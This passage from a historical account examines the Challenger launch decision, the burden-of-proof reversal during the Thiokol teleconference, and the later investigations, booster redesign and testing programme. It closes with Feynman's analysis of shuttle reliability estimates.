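Mason then polled four managers: himself, Kilminster, Lund and Calvin Wiggins, who ran the space division. Boisjoly recalled that Mason told Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason explained that nobody could calculate how long the primary ring would take to move, so someone had to make a judgment. When William Rogers, the chairman, asked whether this had put pressure on a subordinate, Mason said he hoped not, but that people could interpret it that way.

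Mason said he had left the engineers out of the poll because he already knew that "we were not going to be unanimous". He believed that at least two of them supported a launch, but agreed that neither engineer had said he had changed his mind. Boisjoly did not remember any engineer speaking in favour of launching that evening.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Marshall asked for the recommendation in writing, and in the fax he signed, Kilminster conceded most of what the engineers had argued. He accepted that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat, and that more gas might get past the primary ring than on 51-C. But he called the temperature data "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blow-by" and relied on the erosion margin and the secondary O-ring, even though NASA had officially treated the joint since 1982 as having no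 dependable backup. Thiokol's managers set no minimum temperature. Mason said they had considered only the 29°F forecast, although an earlier prediction of 18°F had caused "a lot of apprehension".

### Proving that the motor would fail

Lund explained his change of mind by saying that Thiokol had always had to defend its position that it was ready to fly. That evening, he testified, "the roles kind of switched", and he and his colleagues looked for a way to prove to Marshall that the motor would not work. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He did not recognise the switch in roles until several days later.

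Boisjoly and McDonald felt the same reversal. McDonald contrasted the call with the readiness reviews he was used to, where Marshall had made him explain in detail why very small defects, such as a loss of vacuum while a nozzle part was curing, were safe.

The *burden of proof* determines the outcome when neither side can prove its case. NASA normally placed it on those who said a system was safe, so missing data was a reason not to launch. If those who say a system is unsafe have to prove it instead, the launch can go ahead when data are missing. The engineers' main complaint was that they did not know how the joint would behave at 29°F, which was a sufficient reason to wait under NASA's usual rule.

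The engineers could not have met the reversed burden of proof even with much better tests. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of the six field joints did not fail. Whether a joint leaked depended on temperature, its gap, its putty and chance. More tests could have shown that cold made failure more likely, but not that this motor was certain to fail.

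Mulloy and Hardy both denied reversing the burden of proof when they testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident on 26 February. They said they tested the logic of every recommendation, whether it was for or against launching. Mulloy added that he would have questioned Kilminster just as hard if Thiokol had first recommended launching without solid data. The astronaut Sally Ride suggested to Hardy that both sides might be describing the evening honestly, because contractors were so used to Marshall asking whether they were sure a system was safe that hard questions about a decision not to fly could feel like pressure to change it.

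Ride's suggestion explains how the burden of proof could shift without anyone intending it. If Marshall demanded conclusive data from both sides, neither recommendation could meet that standard on that night's evidence, and the outcome would depend on the default. Ride asked Mulloy whether he thought he had the data to show that it was safe to launch at those temperatures. He answered "No," which by NASA's usual standard should have stopped the flight. He said he had only recited the available data and asked Thiokol to consider all of it.

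### Mulloy's defence

Mulloy nevertheless had serious reasons to doubt the 53°F limit. No launch commit criterion covered the joint's temperature, and Thiokol was proposing one the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. A 53°F limit would also have affected later winter launches. McDonald remembered Mulloy asking when the shuttle would ever fly under such a rule. Mulloy acknowledged he might have mentioned having to wait until April, but said he had meant that such a large change needed careful thought.

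Mulloy also said that the data "didn't hang together". Gas had got past O-rings at 75°F as well as at 53°F, and after 51-C Thiokol had told him that the next flight could suffer the same damage and still be safe. 53°F was the lowest temperature on any earlier flight, but no test had shown that the joint worked at 53°F and failed at 52°F. When McDonald argued during the caucus for waiting at least until the joint reached 40°F, Mulloy saw no logic in it, because if the engineers' data showed that the joint was unsafe below 53°F, it was also unsafe at 40°F.

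Lund had offered 53°F as the limit of what Thiokol knew, though these are good objections to treating it as a measured safety limit. He told investigators that "we just don't know how much further we can go". Data from the 24 flights could not settle this, since none had launched with its joints below 53°F. The blow-by at 75°F made it harder to blame temperature alone, but it was not reassuring. Commissioners asked both Mason and Hardy whether trouble in warm weather should have made them more worried about cold. Hardy replied that it was a reason to study and eliminate blow-by, but that cold could only make it last longer.

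Hardy's confidence depended on the secondary O-ring. He reasoned that any gas passing the primary would immediately press on the secondary and seal it before the joint had rotated. He therefore saw no added risk at the predicted temperatures. But the secondary ring would be cold too, and the 30°F tests had not included rotation. Mulloy conceded to Neil Armstrong, the Commission's vice chairman, that given the resilience results he had seen that night, the secondary might not work once the joint had rotated.

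Officials up to Level I had approved the joint's Criticality 1 rating. Even if Hardy was right about the seal, Ride did not think engineers should be able to treat the joint as having a backup the day before a launch without the same approval.

Witnesses also disagreed about Thiokol's motive. Rogers suggested that the company had felt commercial pressure, because its contract was due for renewal and NASA was considering a second supplier. Mulloy replied that Thiokol was the only supplier and would pay a $10 million penalty if its motor caused a catastrophic failure. Mason said the caucus had not discussed the schedule. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". The testimony is stronger evidence that Marshall urged the reversal than that Thiokol had a commercial motive, since Lund's account of the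 reversed burden of proof would explain his change of mind without one.

### Silence on the line

After Kilminster read out the new recommendation, Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed or had further comments. Nobody spoke, and the call ended at about 11:15 p.m. Mulloy and Hardy testified that they therefore did not know Thiokol's engineers still objected. The sites had muted their microphones during the caucus, so nobody at Marshall or Kennedy had heard Thompson and Boisjoly argue against launching.

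Boisjoly was in the room in Utah and kept quiet. He felt he had already had his say, and he accepted that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. Objecting now would have meant contradicting his company's vice president in front of its customer. Reinartz invited objections but did not require anyone to state a position, so he could not tell whether those who stayed silent agreed or had given up arguing.

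Ben Powers, a propulsion engineer at Marshall, also dissented, telling the booster's chief engineer and his own supervisor that he was concerned about the O-rings. The supervisor later said he had taken this concern into account when advising Hardy, but Hardy learned of it only after the accident.

Hardy and Mulloy both accepted that knowing about the dissent would have mattered. Rogers asked Hardy what he would have done if Kilminster had told him that a few managers favoured launching and all the engineers were still opposed. Hardy said, "I would not have accepted it." Mulloy said he would have asked Kilminster how he could recommend a launch, and would have asked Hardy how he could agree. But both already knew that half an hour earlier Thiokol's engineers had recommended against launching, and neither asked what had changed their minds.

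McDonald did speak up, but only to the NASA managers at Kennedy, not to the whole conference. He told them that he would not sign the recommendation, and that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the conditions the motor was qualified for. He said he would cancel the flight because of the cold O-rings, the ice on the pad, and a storm that was driving the booster recovery ships back towards shore. The managers told him that these concerns were not his problem, but that they would pass them on as advice.

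### Why Aldrich and Moore did not know

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They told him about the ships and discussed the possible loss of the boosters' parachutes and nose sections. McDonald, who came in partway through, recalled an estimate of close to $1 million for this equipment. They also talked briefly about the ice, but Mulloy did not mention the argument with Thiokol. McDonald assumed that they had discussed the O-rings before he arrived.

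Mulloy explained that the launch commit criteria included the weather in the recovery area and required him to discuss it if it was outside the limits. The O-ring question violated no criterion and, in his view, needed no waiver. "It was clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved," he testified. The joint had no temperature criterion because, as Mulloy also testified, the engineers studying its seals had not thought of their work as developing one. His reasoning was circular, because he treated the lack of a criterion as a reason not to tell the people who could have imposed one.

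Aldrich interpreted the rules differently. He told the Commission that programme requirements called for critical problems to go to Level II and, through him, to Level I. He inferred that Marshall's booster managers had not thought this problem significant enough to report.

At about 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told Lucas that Thiokol had raised a concern and they had resolved it, and he saw Kilminster's fax. Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had initially opposed a launch below 53°F. He told neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the head of Level I. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported his explanation that the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell them. Lucas was outside the launch decision chain, which ran from Mulloy through Reinartz and Aldrich to Moore. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's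 objections.

### Ice and the 8-degree reading

Overnight, crews let water run slowly through the pad's pipes to keep them from freezing. Wind blew the water over the service tower, where large amounts of it froze. Rockwell, which built the Orbiter, worried that the engines would throw ice against the heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, head of Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that the company considered the launch unsafe.

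Rockwell's message reached the Mission Management Team in a weaker form. At the team's 9 a.m. meeting, Rockwell's representative said, by his own account, that the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich remembered that the representative declined to give an "unqualified go" but did not ask NASA to stop. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would not reach the Orbiter. Three senior officials recommended going ahead, and Aldrich agreed.

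John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, said he had never used the words "no-go". He had told NASA that serious damage was unlikely but that he could not prove the launch was safe, and "normally that's what we were asked to do". The Commission concluded that ice had not caused the accident. It found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but it also criticised NASA for apparently expecting Rockwell to show that the launch was unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe. This time the concern had reached Level II, so the burden of proof could shift even when a warning reached higher management.

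Between 7 and 9 a.m. the ice team also measured the vehicle's surface temperature with an infrared thermometer. The readings were about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the aft end of the right booster, in the area of the joint that later failed. The team did not report them because no launch commit criterion covered surface temperature.

The 8°F reading was probably not the temperature of the O-rings. Investigators later put the coldest point of the failed joint at about 28°F. But the reading was 21 degrees below the forecast on which Thiokol's managers had based their recommendation, and well below the 18°F that had alarmed them the day before. Anyone who knew both the reading and the forecast would have had good reason to call Thiokol in Utah. The ice team had no instructions to look for such a discrepancy, and Thiokol had given NASA no minimum temperature to compare with the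 reading.

### What a better rule could have changed

A rule against launching outside the tested range without positive evidence of safety would have stopped the countdown that evening, and applying it would have required no new tests. Everyone on the call knew that 29°F was 24 degrees below the coldest flight, and it was also below the coldest ground firing.

Rules about communication might also have been enough to prevent the launch. If Marshall had had to report any contractor's recommendation against launching, even one the contractor later withdrew, Aldrich and Moore would have heard about the 53°F limit. Thomas testified that with this information "we wouldn't have launched if it hadn't been 53 degrees". There is some reason to doubt this, both because he said it after the accident, when it was easy to believe, and because of Aldrich's decision about the ice. If each senior engineer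 had been asked for a position, Hardy and Mulloy would have learned of the disagreement, which they said would have affected their decisions.

Waiting would probably have had few immediate drawbacks. A Marshall manager on the call expected mornings in the fifties by about Thursday, two days after the planned launch. McDonald had also suggested launching late on the afternoon of the 28th, when he expected 48 to 50°F. The NASA managers told him they had rejected this because of a problem with visibility or weather at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic.

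Only better data could have shown what temperature was safe. In tests after the accident, an O-ring in a gap as narrow as the failed joint's sealed consistently only at 55°F or above. McDonald's fallback of 40°F, which he based on his understanding of the motor's qualification, might therefore have been too cold, and so might the afternoon launch he suggested. The engineers' minimum of 53°F was close to the 55°F found in the tests, but they could not have known this. They had chosen 53°F because it was the temperature of their coldest flight. Boisjoly and Thompson had been trying since October to run more tests of how cold affected the rings, but machine breakdowns and other priorities had delayed the work.

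Even a well-chosen temperature limit would not have fixed the joint. Joseph Sutter, another commissioner, suggested to Mulloy that the seal might be "tender" even at 80°F, and Mulloy agreed. If NASA had waited for a warmer morning, *Challenger*'s crew would still have flown with a joint design that had let gas past the primary O-ring at 75°F.

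## The investigations and the requalified booster, 1986 to 1988

The investigators examined the launch decision, how NASA had certified the joint's design, and why no one had withdrawn that certification despite years of damaged seals.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found four faults in the checks before launch. NASA and Thiokol had not adequately tested or certified the joint. Marshall's system for tracking anomalies focused only on those outside past experience, so reviews stopped covering erosion as it became familiar. Managers above Marshall did not see the launch constraint or its waivers. Marshall also tended to keep serious problems to itself and try to solve them internally, which the Commission called "management isolation".

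### Tests that NASA did not run

In the joint's first important test, in September 1977, engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. They wanted to know whether the steel would hold, and it did. But instruments between the O-rings showed the tang and clevis bending apart, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would close. Arnold Thompson told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the opening at the primary ring was as much as 0.052 inches.

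Both O-rings also leaked. Dunar and Waring's *The Challenger Accident* (1999), a chapter in their history of Marshall, reports that Thiokol blamed wear and considered the design sound, because the engineers had pressurised the same rings 20 times and the leaks came only in the last cycles. Wear might have explained the leaks, but not the gap that the instruments had measured. Thiokol questioned those measurements too, and scheduled no test specifically to settle how the joint moved.

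In 1980 a committee reviewing the whole shuttle before its first flight asked NASA to test the joint at full scale by firing motors with their propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90°F, and by pressurising a case, with one of the joint's two O-rings removed, until it burst. The second test could have shown whether a single ring would hold by itself, which managers and engineers were still disputing on the night before *Challenger*'s launch. NASA replied that its earlier burst tests, its laboratory work, seven motor firings and the tests already planned for a lighter case were enough. The committee accepted this and found the motor's certification satisfactory that September.

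The seven firings were weaker evidence than they looked. After assembling the test motors, engineers crawled through the hollow centre of the propellant and packed extra putty into any gaps. Dunar and Waring recount that NASA's investigation teams criticised this after the accident, along with the failure to simulate launch loads or to test at extreme temperatures. The firings were therefore not *testing as flown*, which means testing a system in the configuration and environment in which it will operate. George Hardy, who had managed the booster project at Marshall during those years, said that the tests had been too few and too mild. To save money, Marshall had shifted from testing separate parts early to testing whole motors late, when changing the joint was expensive.

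### Safety staff outside the decisions

After many hours of testimony, the Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety, reliability or quality engineer to the teleconference on 27 January, and none sat on the Mission Management Team.

At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety, reliability and quality assurance across the agency. Of his staff of 20, one person spent 25 percent of their time on these matters for the shuttle, and another spent 10 percent. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development. Most of Kennedy's safety offices likewise reported to the supervisors responsible for getting shuttles ready. Johnson had a large safety staff, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware.

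NASA had also reduced what the project offices had to report. Until 1983, Level III had to send Level II every problem, trend and closure involving flight-critical hardware. A directive of 7 March 1983 limited this to problems with hardware that several projects shared, or with the physical connections between parts of the shuttle, so Level II no longer received routine reports on booster problems. Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at Johnson, had submitted the change, and he explained in 1986 that he had wanted to streamline the system for the shuttle's operational phase. Three weeks after the directive, headquarters approved the waiver that allowed the joint to fly without a dependable backup.

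Marshall issued a monthly list of open problems, but in 1984 and 1985 it sent none of these lists to Level II's managers. One copy went to an engineer in Johnson's flight control division. A 1981 letter had asked the projects to present flight anomalies to Level II before closing them, but its sample paperwork referred to test flights, and people could have assumed that the 1983 directive replaced it. Marshall did break a separate rule, still in force, that required it to report launch constraints, but the rules either allowed much of its silence or were unclear about it.

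Nobody had studied the O-ring damage as a trend. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, conceded that his staff had the data, which, once properly assembled, "just jumps off the page at you". The Commission attributed part of the neglect to NASA's decision to call the shuttle operational after four test flights. Managers expected routine flights to need less safety work, and staff numbers at Marshall fell while the flight rate and the number of anomalies rose. When *Challenger* took off, nobody had evaluated what a serious brake failure and more O-ring erosion on the previous flight meant for this one.

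The Commission thought that an effective safety organisation might have prevented the accident. It would probably have had a better chance of doing so in the two years before the launch than on the last night. A safety engineer on the teleconference would have had the same incomplete data as everyone else, though without having to please a customer or defend a flight. During 1984 and 1985, the same engineer could have plotted the damage, corrected the 1R labels and asked for the missing tests.

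### The House committee blames technical judgement

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) appeared on 29 October, after ten hearings with 60 witnesses. The Committee agreed with most of the Commission's findings, including those on testing and on the safety staff, but disagreed about the underlying cause. It thought the Commission had implied that communication and procedures were to blame. The Committee instead blamed "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by senior people at NASA and its contractors.

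The Committee argued that information about the joint had been widely available and had reached every level of shuttle management, including through at least one detailed briefing at headquarters. Nobody had proposed grounding the fleet, and NASA had kept flying while it worked through a 27-month programme of corrections. The Committee found that the readiness reviews had given people ample opportunity to raise hardware problems. It accepted that middle managers had filtered what they passed upwards, but found no evidence that they had suppressed anything they considered significant. It criticised Marshall for not telling Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore about the teleconference, but saw no evidence that telling them would have changed the outcome.

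The headquarters briefing of August 1985 supports the Committee's case, because flights continued after it. The case is weaker on cold weather, because officials at headquarters had received neither the warning about temperature nor the results of the cold O-ring tests. Poor judgement at Thiokol and Marshall had left those officials poorly informed. The launch director's testimony that he would have waited for 53°F also counts against the Committee.

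Dunar and Waring similarly argue that Marshall's managers said little about the joint because they sincerely believed it was safe, but that this confidence rested on weak engineering analysis. If they are right, stricter reporting rules would have had limited effect, because managers who think a problem is harmless will report it as harmless.

The House Committee on Science and Technology also found that different levels of NASA management disagreed about what a launch constraint was. Managers had often found reasons to accept a problem and waived the constraint when they should have corrected the problem, and some of those reasons were not based on sound engineering. On certification, the Committee was most troubled that experts at Thiokol, at NASA and from outside had all reviewed the motor without noticing that the tests were inadequate. If NASA could not explain why, it could not be sure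 that the rest of the shuttle's hardware was any better. The Committee shared Richard Feynman's concerns, raised in an appendix to the Commission's report, about how NASA certified engine parts. It also accepted that Congress had helped create the pressure for 24 flights a year.

### What the Commission asked for

President Reagan directed NASA to carry out the Commission's recommendations. Those that bore on verification were:

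- Change the joint, without ruling out any design too early because of schedule, cost or reliance on existing hardware.
- Certify the new joint with tests that match the launch configuration as closely as possible and cover the full range of operating conditions, including temperature, and consider firing test motors upright.
- Have the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, set up an independent committee to oversee the redesign.
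- Review every Criticality 1 and 1R item and the analyses of the hazards they posed.
- Create a safety office that reports directly to NASA's administrator.
- Set a policy for imposing and removing launch constraints, and record the readiness reviews and Mission Management Team meetings.

The House committee added that NASA should consider tests that applied the heat and structural loads of a launch together and in the right order. It also wanted each main contractor to state clearly, just before a launch, whether it was ready.

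NASA needed strong evidence that the booster was safe because the crew could not escape if it failed. In 1973 NASA had dropped plans for a system to cut off the boosters' thrust in an emergency, partly because strengthening the Orbiter to withstand the jolt would have added 19,600 pounds. When headquarters raised the idea again in 1982, the director of Johnson advised against more study and called some of the failures that would require such a system "very remote". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident explained that NASA had relied on design and testing to rule out any failure during the first two minutes of flight that the crew would have to escape. The gaps in the joint's testing therefore also undermined the case for flying without an escape system.

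### The new joint

NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* described the work in mid-1987. By then, Thiokol and NASA had settled on a joint that kept the tang, the clevis and the two O-rings but changed almost everything about how these parts worked.

Engineers added a lip, called the capture feature, to the tang. It gripped the inner leg of the clevis and kept the two from bending far apart. The lip also carried a third O-ring, to block heat and push the primary ring in the right direction. Before the accident, Marshall had already scheduled a motor firing to test a capture feature on 13 February 1986, which turned out to be sixteen days after *Challenger* was lost.

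The engineers widened the O-ring grooves so that a fully squeezed ring filled no more than 90 percent of its groove, which left room for gas to get behind it and press it into place. But the rings no longer depended on that pressure, because the joint now kept them squeezed throughout the burn. NASA required them to stay sealed even if the joint opened twice as far as expected. A second leak-check port allowed technicians to leave both rings on the correct side of their grooves. The engineers replaced the putty with rubber insulation that had a flap to seal against the next segment.

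NASA could not find a better rubber for the O-rings. The National Research Council (1987) reported in January that materials that stayed springy in the cold deteriorated in the grease that protected the steel from rust. NASA therefore kept the original rubber and wrapped each field joint in a heater to hold it at 75°F or above. The heaters kept the rubber warm enough to spring back quickly, but they were one more thing that could fail, and the Council's panel worried that overheating might weaken the glued insulation.

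### Predictions before tests

The Council's panel, chaired by Guyford Stever, reported directly to NASA's administrator. According to NASA, its task included evaluating the certification requirements as well as overseeing the design.

The National Research Council's panel was critical at first, judging in August 1986 that the proposed test programme met "a minimal requirement" at best (National Research Council, 1986). The panel asked NASA to use old motor cases to try to reproduce *Challenger*'s failure, because nobody was certain why the leaking joint had apparently sealed itself for almost a minute. If the engineers had misunderstood the failure, they might correct the wrong weakness.

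In January 1987 the panel complained that the schedule was "success-oriented", with little time to change the design if a test went badly. The first three full-scale tests of a joint, all with the original case design, had each given results that the engineers' analysis had not predicted. For example, gas could leak past the seals well before the pressure or the gap reached its peak. The panel asked the engineers to write down their predictions and the criteria for passing before every major test, and to explain afterwards any difference between the predictions and the results.

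These were ordinary engineering practices, as the panel noted, but they addressed the main faults in how NASA had treated the old joint. A written prediction tests whether engineers understand a design, even when the hardware survives. Criteria fixed in advance cannot be changed to fit the result, as NASA had changed its "experience base" for O-ring erosion flight after flight.

NASA could not make up for weak understanding with sheer numbers. The National Research Council (1987) concluded in June that it was not feasible to fire enough full-size motors to measure their reliability statistically. A solid rocket motor also burns only once, so nobody can try out the one that will fly. The engineers instead worked upwards from small tests to large ones. By mid-1987 NASA counted:

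- ten firings of small motors, holding 70 pounds of propellant, to compare sealed and unsealed insulation;
- four firings of 400-pound motors, to study gas flowing around the joint;
- fourteen trials of stacking and separating full-size segments, with eight pressure tests in between, to check the fit and the forces on the joint;
- three full-scale tests of the nozzle joint, one with the old design and two with new bolts to limit its movement;
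- four full-scale tests of the field joint.

Two of the field-joint tests used *Challenger*'s design at 20°F, one with a defect built into the putty. The other two combined the old steel cases with the new insulation, with and without flaws, and neither produced erosion or blow-by. Another rig, the transient pressure test article, could pressurize the joint while applying the forces that the External Tank exerted on the booster.

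In the full-scale joint tests, propellant burned for less than a second. This covered the moment of ignition, but the panel was concerned that it might be too short to reveal other ways a joint could fail. Only firing a full-size motor for its full two minutes could reveal those. NASA did six of these firings before the next shuttle flight and left a seventh until later. The table draws on NASA's plan and the panel's letters.

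| Full-length firing | What it was meant to test |
|---|---|
| Engineering test motor, 27 May 1987 | nozzle changes and stiffening rings, with the old type of joints |
| Development motor 8 | the new field and nozzle joints together for the first time |
| Development motor 9 | the new design again, with harder demands on the nozzle |
| Qualification motor 6 | joints with flaws that inspectors might miss |
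| Qualification motor 7 | the motor at its highest specified temperature, with simulated flight loads |
| Production verification motor | primary O-rings deliberately exposed to the motor's gas |
| Qualification motor 8, after the return to flight | the motor at its lowest specified temperature, with simulated flight loads |

### Breaking the joint on purpose

The new insulation made the O-rings harder to test. If it worked, no gas would reach the rings, so a perfect firing would not show whether they could seal. The old putty had similarly masked the rings in the leak check. The engineers therefore cut paths through the barriers so that gas would reach the rings and test their seal.

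Engineers then had to decide how severe a flaw to build into the test hardware. Testing too small a flaw would prove little, while testing one that could never occur in a real booster might lead them to reject a good design. In June 1987 the panel said that the programme depended on identifying the "worst credible" flaw. It was most worried about the nozzle joint, where sliding the parts together could leave holes in the adhesive. If a hole ran through both the adhesive and the extra O-ring in front of the primary O-ring, the panel expected heat to damage the primary, which NASA's requirements did not allow.

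NASA's rule was that the seals must show no erosion and no blow-by (gas leaking past a seal). In March 1988 the National Research Council (1988) set out how the rule should apply to three kinds of test. A joint built exactly as for flight had to meet it in full, as did a joint with a flaw that the leak check could not detect, since a real booster might contain one. When engineers deliberately let the motor's pressure reach a primary O-ring, some erosion of that ring was acceptable, but no gas could get past it and the secondary ring had to stay undamaged.

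The last criterion resembles the "allowable" erosion of 1984, when Thiokol and Marshall excused damage that had appeared, contrary to the design, in joints that had carried crews. This time, however, the engineers had deliberately removed the ring's protection on a motor bolted to a test stand, and they had decided beforehand what would count as failure. The production verification motor provided the only test of whether the primary rings in both kinds of joint could hold for an entire burn, and the panel considered it essential to certification. The test came more than eight years after the 1980 committee had asked to see how the old joint performed with one ring missing.

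The programme also rejected a part that might have flown successfully, whereas before the accident a motor that came back with damaged seals had counted as a success. Firing development motor 9 badly damaged its outer boot ring, which helps protect the flexible bearing on which the nozzle swivels. The panel thought the motor might still have completed a flight, but that the ring's margins of safety were "intolerably small". NASA replaced the ring with an alternative design it had already tested on development motor 8.

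Analysis had originally favoured the ring design that later failed. The National Research Council (1988) explained in its last letter before the launch, in September 1988, that the calculations had left out twisting forces, used the wrong loads and applied an unsuitable definition of failure. The panel thought the programme had sometimes trusted such studies too much. The ring was one of the few parts for which NASA had tested a second design in a full-scale, full-length firing, and having that design ready saved many months.

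### What remained undone in September 1988

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA, wrote that the agency had "followed scrupulously" the Commission's recommendations. The Research Council's letters support a more qualified judgement, at least for the booster.

NASA only partly followed the recommendation to keep design options open. It made using existing hardware a secondary objective after safety, because new steel cases took a long time to obtain. The National Research Council concluded that the engineers had therefore worked on fixing the problems of one design without gathering the evidence to select the best one. The panel had argued for more alternatives but accepted that NASA's approach was an effective way to resume flights quickly.

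The tests did not yet cover the full range of temperatures. NASA postponed the cold firing of qualification motor 8 until after the first flight, on condition that it took place before any launch in cold weather. The panel agreed in March. The condition kept the shuttle within its tested range, which no rule had done in January 1986, but it relied on managers to observe the limit.

NASA considered upright test firings, as the Commission had asked, but decided against them. Its engineers judged that a horizontal motor put greater demands on the joint and insulation, and the panel had pointed out in 1986 that the same money and time could go toward more horizontal tests. NASA built a second horizontal stand that could push and bend a motor during firing. This brought the tests closer to flight conditions, though no stand could fully reproduce a launch.

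For that reason the panel wanted measurements from real flights. NASA had planned to carry instruments on the first six flights as part of the verification programme, then decided to remove them after the third, apparently to save money. The panel was disappointed and asked for funds to continue the measurements. NASA had also deleted a test that would burst a full-size case, and the panel had asked NASA to reinstate it before the next flight. By September the test was on the list of work for later, along with determining whether the cases could survive 20 uses.

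NASA also continued to issue waivers. The aft skirt, the structure at the base of the booster, had failed to carry the load its specification required, even after a redesign added several hundred pounds. NASA waived the requirement for the first flight, and the panel agreed because it did not think safety was in question. The first pair of boosters had many other waivers and deviations, partly because Thiokol had built them while the certification tests were still under way. The panel examined a few of the most significant and found no errors in NASA's reasoning. It warned, however, that some requirements were impractical and that no booster would ever meet them. It wanted NASA to change those requirements where it was safe and stop waiving them.

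The review of critical items had produced so many mandatory inspections that the panel feared minor details would overwhelm inspectors. The independence of the reviews was also uncertain. NASA held its critical design review, which checks whether a design meets its requirements, after Thiokol had built the first boosters. Panel members who attended the meetings in early 1988 found the discussion free and open, but could not distinguish the role of NASA's Level III managers from that of the contractor.

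Despite these gaps, the panel concluded that NASA had "a reasonable basis" for believing that the main repair had corrected the field joint's faults. It was less certain about the nozzle joint, where holes could still form in the adhesive, but in tests with realistic holes, too little gas had come through to endanger the seals. The panel based these conclusions on engineering judgement and on what it called a necessarily small number of tests. It did not object to the launch and left NASA to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

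The shuttle *Discovery* lifted off on 29 September 1988, according to ASAP's next annual report. NASA's *Return to Flight* records that it landed in California on 3 October, before the cold-weather firing of its redesigned motor.

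## What the tests and flights could prove, 1986 to 2002

NASA resumed shuttle flights in 1988 relying on engineering judgement and a small number of tests, because nobody could fire enough motors to measure how often one would fail. The same had been true of the original booster. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and managers treated that record as evidence about the next flight. After the accident, a physicist and several statisticians worked out how much could be inferred from the record, and whether NASA could have learned from the O-ring damage on those flights that cold was a danger.

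### Estimates a thousand times apart

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end with the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the lowest of these rates, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

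Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier solid rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Some of those flights were early ones of new designs, so Feynman suggested a failure rate of 1 in 50 for a mature rocket. He thought special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. A shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk per flight.

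NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets had carried no crews. In a 1985 safety analysis for missions with a plutonium power supply, they wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also preferred engineering judgement to numerical probabilities, citing the high success rate of past crewed flights. Feynman objected that they relied on the historical record but refused to count its failures. He also asked why, if judgement was to replace numerical probabilities, the managers' judgement differed so much from the engineers'.

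Ullian's count is only a rough guide to the shuttle's risk because it mixes many designs, and Feynman's allowance for extra care was a judgement. But NASA's figure was about 2,000 times lower than the rate for mature rockets, and its officials had offered no comparable evidence for the difference.

Feynman also objected to the way managers treated O-ring damage as evidence of safety. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because a test ring had failed only when engineers cut it three times as deep as the erosion on flight 51-C. Engineers normally use the term for spare strength. They might build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than they think. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because it was not designed to crack, just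 as the O-rings were not designed to erode.

The erosion calculations also relied on an uncertain exponent. In its model, Thiokol calculated the heat reaching the rubber from reasonable physical laws, then assumed that the depth of erosion varied as the heat raised to the power 0.58. It got that exponent by fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice as high as the line and others half as high, so Feynman considered erosion of twice the predicted depth quite possible from this uncertainty alone. In 1984, the readiness reviews had accepted a margin of less than 6 percent.

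### Cracked blades and checked software

Feynman examined the shuttle's main engines and computers to find out whether the booster was an exception. Engine makers usually test materials first, then components, then the complete engine. NASA's engineers had put the main engine together all at once, with little prior study of its parts, so faults were expensive to trace and hard to correct.

The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, his guess implied a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems. The manufacturer's engineers estimated the total risk at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent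 consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's management again claimed 1 in 100,000.

The rules for certifying the engines had also loosened. NASA seems to have started with a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the certified time. Because crews replaced major parts so often, NASA began to apply the rule to components instead of whole engines. Then inspectors found cracks in turbine blades in the high-pressure fuel pump. The earliest had appeared by the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit for all blades of that type.

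The limit no longer included the factor of two. Its defenders called it conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and half of that was 1,900. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. No one knew when the earliest cracks had formed, either. The last inspection that found no cracks was at 1,100 seconds, and later experiments produced cracks at 1,150.

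The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA eventually counted only a broken one, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that this might turn out to be safe, because three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades without a blade breaking. But he doubted that anyone knew cracks would always grow so slowly.

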